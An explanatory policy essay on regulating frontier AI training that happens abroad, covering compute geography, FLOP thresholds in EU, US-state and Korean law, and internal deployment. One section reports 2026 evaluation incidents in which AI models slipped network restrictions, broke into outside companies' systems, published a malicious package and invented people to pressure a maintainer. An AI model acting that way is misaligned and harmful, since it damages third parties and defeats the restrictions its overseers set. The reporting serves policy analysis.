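# Whether AI regulation should target training of very large systems when most of that training happens abroad

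## What counts as training a very large system, and where does it happen?

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the model turns questions into useful answers. A government worried about what such a model can do may regulate how a company trains it, how the company sells it, or how people use it. Rules on training apply earliest, but a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, carry out the largest training runs, so for most governments these rules would cover something that happens in another country. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such rules are worth making.

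"Very large" has no natural boundary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation models" for general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computation to produce, and "frontier models" for the most capable of these. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both long since overtaken. In an earlier summary of an early series of workshops on the subject, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist noted that a frontier model can mean either a model at the current cutting edge, a class that moves as the field advances, or any model above a fixed level of risk, a class that fills up with models far behind the best. They thought the moving definition more workable, and it is also closer to ordinary usage.

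### From chips to a model in use

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialised chips in AI data centres, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. A data-centre company builds a cluster by installing tens of thousands of these chips and connecting them with fast links so that they can work on one calculation. There may be several firms between the cluster's owner and the people who train on it. According to the research group Epoch AI, Oracle was expected to lease the cluster at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

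The law can regulate any of these firms. Export controls can keep the chips from leaving a country. A know-your-customer rule, like those for banks, can require a cloud company to find out who is renting very large amounts of compute and for what purpose. Toner and Fist considered this one of the lighter requirements available. They warned that heavy requirements might drive developers to use scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder for a regulator to monitor.

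The developer begins with pretraining on the cluster. The model's weights start as random numbers. The model reads some text and predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months and trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. A law could require the developer to report the training run, hold a licence for it, or protect the weights from theft. Toner and Fist thought reporting was feasible immediately, through a registry of planned and finished models that would record training compute, test results and security practices. They thought licences were premature because agencies had little AI expertise and the field had no settled methods of risk management. They wrote before any of today's frontier AI laws existed.

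In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the same weights further on worked examples, on people's ratings of answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model learns to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, to reason at length and to use tools. Post-training can happen in a different country from pretraining, because the weights are a file that the developer can copy to another cluster. It also has no clear end, since developers keep updating models that are already on sale. This is the natural stage for a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, though any such law has to specify which version of the model it covers.

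The company's own staff are usually the first to use a finished model, to write code or run experiments, sometimes well before any customer sees it. During this internal deployment, nothing has been sold or sent abroad, so only a government with authority over the company or its computers has much basis for regulating it.

Once a developer releases a model, the countries where its customers live can also regulate it, by making a safety assessment or a published safety plan a condition of entering their markets. In most cases the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet, but some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Each answer requires a new computation, called inference, which often runs on servers near the user. The banks, hospitals and individuals who use the model are subject to their own country's law.

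### What a FLOP measures

Lawmakers who want to single out the largest training runs mostly do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A cluster's capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

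Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit of account. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that 40% of the peak goes into useful work:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

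A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, therefore takes this cluster about a month. Larger clusters shorten the time a great deal. Among the plans that Epoch AI listed in 2025 was an expansion of xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, to 550,000 newer chips with a combined peak of about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At the same 40%, they would finish the run in about two days. (That peak is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the same machine does twice as many operations per second, so a FLOP is a slightly less solid unit than it looks.)

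### Three meanings of "abroad"

A training run can be abroad because the computers are in another country, because the developer is headquartered there, or because the company that owns or operates the cloud is. The host country is where the computers are. The home country is where the developer is headquartered, and its courts can compel the developer. The cloud company may be based in either of these countries or in a third.

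Suppose that OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a planned one-gigawatt "Stargate UAE" cluster there, part of a larger campus that the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with American partners, though the listing is not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model there. The United Arab Emirates would be the host, and could inspect the building or cut off its power. The United States would be the home country, and could order the company to hand over documents or stop the run. Which government had power over the operator would depend on which of the partners ran the machines. The run would be abroad in every sense for a country such as Kenya, but for the United States it would be abroad mainly in the location of the computers.

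Chinese developers can be in a similar position. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted them to rent computing power outside China. The US government tightened those rules in November.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, the paper's stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value of all projects. These figures are rough, because the operator could not be identified for projects worth 36% of the total, coverage of China is thin, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024. Still, the American share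 would be sizeable even if every unidentified operator turned out to be local. A country that builds data centres at home to control them may find that the US government has a claim on the operator.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split across the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity within the country accounts for one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one position held by its firms and four hosted on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor local activity establishes government control by itself.

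### Where the computing capacity is

Developers seldom disclose where a particular training run took place, and governments know little more. The OECD has observed that countries treat AI compute as a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of where training happens.

One method is to track the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases its estimates on customs records and domestic production figures, so they include the chips China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that customs records work because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI also keeps a list of individual clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used that list but treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is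 opaque.

For *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu took a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Three of the providers are American, three Chinese and three European. The researchers asked how much AI compute is located in a country, and the nationality of its owners and chip vendors. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of large, linked data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the counts.

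Another option is to count models. In the figures that The Next Web (2026) reports, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 assigns "notable" models to countries by the developer's nationality. A curator judges which models are notable, and a notable model need not be large.

| Measure | United States | China | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
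| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025, by location | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 | ITPro |
| Leading AI chips, end of 2025, by owner | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Notable models of 2025, by developer | 50 | 30 | The Next Web |

The cloud census is the outlier, with 26 regions in the United States, a fifth of the total, and 27 in the European Union. It counts each region once, whether the region holds a few thousand chips or several hundred thousand, and leaves out clusters that companies such as xAI build for themselves. Size matters most for the largest training runs, so the customs estimates are the better guide. They also show capacity becoming more concentrated in the United States, whose share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China's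 share is about 18% by number of chips, but its chips are weaker on average. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI calls the largest AI data centre in the world.

The census is more useful for showing which countries have any AI cloud capacity at all. Only 33 do, and in nine of those the hardware suits inference but not training. Brazil is the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. If sovereignty requires both data centres on a country's soil and domestic companies to run them, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify.

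Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, rent almost all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. China's ownership figure omits smuggled chips, which make up about a third of the country's total compute on Epoch AI's median estimate.

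None of these shares is a share of training, though. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that much of the world's AI compute does not serve the leading developers, and those developers use part of their compute for inference and experiments. A 10^26 FLOP run also needs only a small part of the world's stock. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 very large sites, three of them in China, amount to about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, of which the 100,000-chip cluster in the example above is less than a quarter of one percent. A country with one percent of the world's capacity could physically host such a run. Frontier developers, however, want the biggest clusters they can get. The commentator Poleg assigns the frontier models in Epoch AI's database to the countries associated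 with them, and calculates that models from the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute.

### Host, home and importing countries

The United States hosts training and is home to frontier developers, and its companies own much of the cloud. China hosts training by its own developers but has far less computing capacity than the United States. The Gulf states hope to host training, though they are not home to many frontier developers. Taiwan matters because it makes nearly everyone's chips.

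Most countries hold none of these positions. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. An importing country uses frontier models but neither hosts their training nor is home to their developers. If a model helps someone write a computer virus or design a pathogen, the damage may well occur in an importing country, whose government has no developer to summon or cluster to inspect. That government does have a market, and sometimes allies or a place in the chip supply chain. The question is whether it should use these to regulate training abroad, and how, or leave training to the host and home countries and regulate only what enters its market.

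## Why regulate training rather than only sale and use?

One reason to regulate training is that AI models can damage other people's computer systems before anyone sells them, as several did in 2026. Rules that cover only sale and use don't apply until someone offers a model in the regulating country's market or uses it there. That is early enough for most products, such as foreign cars, which don't injure anyone while they are still in the factory.

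A training-stage rule is any duty that applies before a model's release. It may cover the training run, the accompanying tests, the protection of the weights, or the developer's own use of the model. This breadth matters because most of the known damage happened during tests.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. They also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service.

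OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model the company never intended to release did most of this. A rule on sale would never have applied to that model. The trouble also started before the tests. During a training run in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) first got onto the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI saw some of this at the time. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

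OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, and Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most software written in Python. The package stayed up for about an hour, 15 systems ran it, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

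Anthropic had hired an outside firm, Irregular, to build these tests, and a misunderstanding between them left the test machines connected to the internet. Meta and Google used the same firm and had similar accidents. Meta admitted its accident in early August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google did not confirm the incidents until September 18, after a newspaper had reported them. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Gemini stopped once it recognised the companies as real.

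A government had an accident of this kind too. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the state, ran American models through a hacking exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

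These losses are modest by the standards of ordinary cybercrime, and nobody has reported an injury. But the victims were third parties who had bought nothing, had no contract and received no warning. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered, so it is hard to say which countries they were in. A public software repository serves programmers everywhere, so those 15 systems could have been in any country.

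### Bad plumbing or a bad model?

In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude had apparently believed them. In September the company withdrew much of that explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30%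 of the time, though always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The cause of the incidents affects what a rule should require. If the fault lay only in a misconfigured network, a duty to isolate test machines would be enough, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. If the fault lies partly in the model, it will also be present when the company uses the model in its own research and, eventually, when customers use it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

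Both sides can cite that last finding. It suggests that safeguards at the point of sale work, but it also means that a model is most dangerous before release, when developers remove the safeguards to test what it can do and no customer-protection law applies.

A rule on how developers contain and monitor their models would have helped Hugging Face, but a duty to report the size of a training run would not. These accidents happened in safety tests, so a law that requires more tests for dangerous capabilities without specifying how to contain them could cause more accidents. After the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure together.

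### Models that never leave the company

Tests last days or weeks, but a developer may use a model internally for much longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will use more of their models internally, because a model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next one, and that help may be worth more than the revenue from renting the model to competitors. Some systems might then never be released outside the company.

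Stix and colleagues worry about two dangers. A model that covertly pursues its own goals might help build its successors and gain access and resources unnoticed in the process. Or the company itself might gather so much economic and political power, out of public view, that it could disrupt democratic institutions. Both dangers are hypothetical, and the 2026 incidents don't confirm them. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Stix and colleagues also acknowledged in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether companies ran internal models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has since provided some evidence that it does, at least in evaluations. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in was running with reduced safeguards.

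Part of the legal gap around internal deployment may close through interpretation. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 passed and proposed texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that the word "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. The paper's summary, which states that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", is a little stronger than these findings. But interpretation doesn't give regulators information about internally deployed models, and they cannot apply a statute to a model they don't know exists.

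Stix and colleagues found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides often require risk evaluation, disclosure of safety information and limits on who inside the organisation may handle the material. For AI, they propose, among other things, that a company share a safety document with selected staff and relevant government agencies before it starts using a powerful model internally. Those agencies would presumably be in the company's home country, so an importing country would see the document only if somebody chose to pass it on.

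Theft of weights is a related problem, because a thief has the model without the developer's monitoring and never sells it. In 2023, Toner and Fist judged security against theft the closest to ready of the heavier duties they considered, because existing standards for secure software would largely carry over. The July break-in makes the worry more concrete, because OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. A skilled foreign intruder might get that far too. OpenAI's responses included tightening access to weights.

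### Publication, and how long a lead lasts

When a developer publishes weights, copies spread to private machines and no recall order can get them back. People often give this as a reason to regulate training. It is better seen as a reason to regulate publication, since the weights of a finished model do no harm to outsiders while they sit on a protected disk. The developer's home government could step in at the moment of release. An importing country can't, because a file published anywhere is available everywhere, with no local sale to which it could attach a condition. (What it can do about the copies afterwards is a separate question.)

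Even without publication, capabilities spread. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from an American security think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. That is roughly a factor of four each year:

$100 million → $25 million after one year → $1.6 million after three years → $100,000 after five years

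These projections are based on trends from early 2024, and their direction matters more than the exact rate. A rule on the largest training runs governs who gets a capability first and how long they alone have it. CNAS accepted that limits on compute would slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it. It still wanted rules in place early, arguing that lawmaking is slow and that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. An importing country can use the years before a capability spreads to repair its hospitals' software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, provided someone tells it what to expect.

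### Few developers, and what they know

Supervising frontier training means watching a few companies, while supervising use means watching every bank, clinic and office that runs a model. Because the largest training runs cost so much, a rule aimed at them automatically spares small firms, though this doesn't settle whether compute is a good trigger for such a rule. The testing accidents suggest that the firms working with the developers are also concentrated. Irregular's setup was behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so one competent inspection might have prevented all of them.

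Having few companies to watch mainly helps the United States and China, though. A regulator in Santiago would have just as few to watch, but none within its jurisdiction. Toner and Fist also mentioned the risk of regulatory capture, in which powerful incumbents shape the rules to suit themselves.

Developers are also the first to learn what a model can do, because they have it first. The US government already shares some of that knowledge. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that OpenAI held weeks of discussions with officials before it widely released its latest models. The government had also considered limiting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but dropped the idea after Anthropic added guardrails. Importing countries had no evident role in that decision, although they had a great deal at stake.

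But developers know less than this argument assumes. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and its first search of its records missed an incident from six months earlier. At OpenAI, the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what a colleague's team had seen in May. If a law had required both companies to report in June all the dangers they knew of, both reports would have been reassuring. A regulator that relies on developers' reports inherits their mistakes. To get more accurate information, a government needs its own testers, as Britain has, or outside evaluators with access to the records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate their incidents, but they did so voluntarily and on agreed terms.

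### The case for regulating use

Opponents of training-stage rules point out that training by itself injures nobody. A model does nothing until someone runs it, connects it to other systems and gives it a task, and it may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Regulators who act before a model is used have to guess what its uses will be. They may burden developers whose models would never have hurt anyone and overlook a mediocre model that a careless hospital relies on for diagnoses.

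When a model learns by acting, the kinds of accidents that happen in use can also happen in training. This does not apply to pretraining, in which a model only predicts text. But in the reinforcement learning that follows, the model acts inside computer systems and the training process rewards it for success. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during this kind of training, and the company found that training had also reinforced the habit of probing for ways around restrictions.

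Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that most harm arises from use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of malicious use of Claude that the company disrupted, in seven areas including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. Other harms don't require a frontier model. While supporting frontier regulation, Toner and Fist gave algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses as examples.

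Existing law already covers many uses of AI. Bank supervisors can hold a bank to its lending rules whatever software it uses, and a medical regulator can demand evidence that a diagnostic tool works. These laws appeal strongly to countries that import AI because they apply equally to American, Chinese and open-weight models and don't require a foreign government's help. They can even cover some events before a model's release. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. But OpenAI is based in the United States, so a prosecutor in another country would be seeking documents and witnesses from abroad. That prosecutor might also struggle to fit the facts to an ordinary hacking offence, which usually requires that a person intended the intrusion, because OpenAI describes actions "that no human directed".

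A country may also have the power to regulate use without being ready to do it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Countries with fewer inspectors than the United States are unlikely to do better.

### Institutions and resilience

The most developed alternative to controlling AI at its source comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research organisation, all three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the speed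 of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, patients benefit late because clinical trials still take years. Enthusiasts for superintelligence tend to ignore this delay, while defenders of existing institutions tend to point it out and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster while keeping them safe. They see institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform.

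They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one part. They think resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected part and should become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want protection beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. They complain that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its executives' view that the progress of the models decides everything.

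The testing accidents give this view some support. The repository's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and a careful maintainer stopped its malicious code in the British case. Hugging Face made the intrusion public five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. But two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing, and AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases. Resilience limited the damage, but the intrusions were still important, and the models involved will soon be out of date.

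None of this rules out training-stage regulation. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, but they object to making it the main defence. The main disagreement is over who will have access to the most capable models. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to be widely available. In that case, most of the danger will come from the many people using them, and an importing country should put its effort into sector law and resilience. If companies instead keep their best models to themselves, as Stix and colleagues expect, sector law will have nothing to act on until something goes wrong. Both are happening now. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the capabilities behind the July break-in soon, yet the model mainly responsible for it was not available to customers.

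For an importing country, the line runs roughly between harms that pass through a seller or a local user and harms that do not.

| Risk to an importing country | Can a rule on sale and use reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A local bank, employer or hospital makes bad or discriminatory decisions with AI | Yes | The user is under local law, wherever the developer trained the model |
| AI fails inside the power grid or another essential service | Yes, if regulators have the skills | The operator is local and usually needs a licence already |
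| Criminals misuse a model that its developer sells in the country | Partly | The country can demand safeguards from the seller, but criminals can buy access elsewhere |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model published abroad | Only against local users | No sale takes place, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Thieves steal a model's weights and run it without safeguards | No | The thief never enters the market, and protecting the weights is the developer's job |
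| A model under test or in training abroad breaks into local systems | No | There is no seller or customer; local defences and criminal law remain |
| A model with hidden faults helps its developer build later models | Only once the later models are on sale | Tests at that point may miss what the earlier model passed on |
| A foreign developer gains great power from a model it keeps to itself | No | Nothing enters the market |

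## Do compute thresholds pick out the systems that matter?

A law that applies before a model goes on sale has to identify the models it covers before anyone outside the company has seen what they can do. The usual test is training compute, which is useful only if it indicates fairly well how dangerous a model is and the regulator can find out how much was used. Finding out is hardest for a government when both the training and the developer are abroad.

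### Estimating compute from the model

The earlier example of 100,000 chips worked out training compute from the cluster. Someone who knows only the finished model can use a different formula:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (roughly another name for the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads in training. Repeated text counts each time the model reads it. The 6 is there because, for each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

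Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and a larger one with 400 billion and 40 trillion:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model ends up just under the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP and the larger one just under California's line of 10^26.

But the formula covers only pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model may write many long attempts at a problem for each adjustment of its weights, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. These used to take little compute compared with pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute in most cases, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier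 AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of total compute and expected the share to grow.

This is enough to change whether each model crosses its threshold. If post-training adds 1%, both models stay below. If it makes up 15% of the total, both go over, with the smaller model at 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger at 1.13 × 10^26.

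### Where the lines are and what counts

President Biden created the first legal threshold in October 2023, with an executive order that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but several legislatures have since adopted the 10^26 figure.

| Law | Threshold | Status | What counts towards the total | Other tests |
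|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | The developer can contest the classification; the Commission can add models below the line |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
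| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Enacted in 2026, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | As in California | As in California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | All training-related compute, including data preparation and fine-tuning (draft rule) | State-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious effects on life, safety or basic rights |
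| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Not specified | None for general-purpose models |

California, Illinois and New York now use nearly the same words. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out California's rule on what to count, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats it almost exactly. New York's law originally had an extra test of $100 million in computing costs and also covered some smaller models derived from larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 removed both, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. All three states now share the compute and revenue tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

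The EU has the most detailed rules for counting compute. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, experiments whose results it discarded, and synthetic data that anyone can download. Its estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was 1.17 × 10^25, which is 17% above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

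Neither the Illinois definition nor South Korea's draft rule mentions synthetic data, but the Korean draft includes data preparation and lets developers subtract any compute that did not materially improve performance. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained to the Korean government in August that the draft does not explain what a material contribution is. A company could therefore calculate three different totals for the same model under the EU, Illinois and South Korean rules without misreporting anything.

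Researchers disagree about what compute a law should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argued that the known relationship between compute and performance is for pretraining compute, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that developers fine-tune too often to keep measuring it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count almost all the compute a developer uses on a project, including on discarded branches, because developers could shift work into any exempt category. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, so that a safety test never pushes a model over the threshold. The growth of post-training since 2024 has weakened Heim and Koessler's argument for counting only pretraining, and the laws now in force mostly count more than that.

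### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue mainly that compute tracks capability better than anything else a regulator can measure early. A model's prediction errors fall regularly as training runs get larger, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in an American law journal, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Jumps like this make it hard to predict a particular danger from compute, but they are also a reason to look closely at any model trained with more compute than its predecessors.

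Besides sparing small firms, compute thresholds have practical advantages. The developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is a single number and easy to calculate. A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without learning anything about the customer's methods.

Heim and Koessler want to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. Developers of models above it would have to notify the government and test for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine what safeguards they need. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, adds that critics who would rather measure danger directly need to explain which models they would test. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, and without some filter every start-up would have to pay for them, mostly to test models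 that obviously pose no such danger.

This is a modest claim, and many objections to thresholds don't address it. Missing dangerous models would be a more serious failure for a filter than catching some harmless ones, whose developers lose only some time and money.

### Where compute and capability come apart

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who argued in 2024 that they are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk, since much depends on how people use a model. Heim and Koessler replied that she had identified real problems but neglected what thresholds are for.

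One of those problems is that training keeps getting more efficient. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would have needed a sixteenth as much three years later:

10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below even the EU's threshold. This matters little if the rule is meant to learn about new dangers early. But to keep a known danger from spreading, regulators would have to lower the threshold every year, until it covered a great many developers.

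Another difficulty is that some of the most valuable training uses little compute. Heim and Koessler themselves reported that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, went further and argued that the age of ever-larger pretraining might be ending. Leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest big runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo put the datasets of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. But the European Commission's guidelines, from July of the same year, list two quite small models trained on 36 trillion tokens each, so developers had by then found or generated more than twice as much. A shift from pretraining to reinforcement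 learning is a problem mainly for the pretraining-only measure that Heim and Koessler preferred. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, and the EU and the American states count it toward their thresholds.

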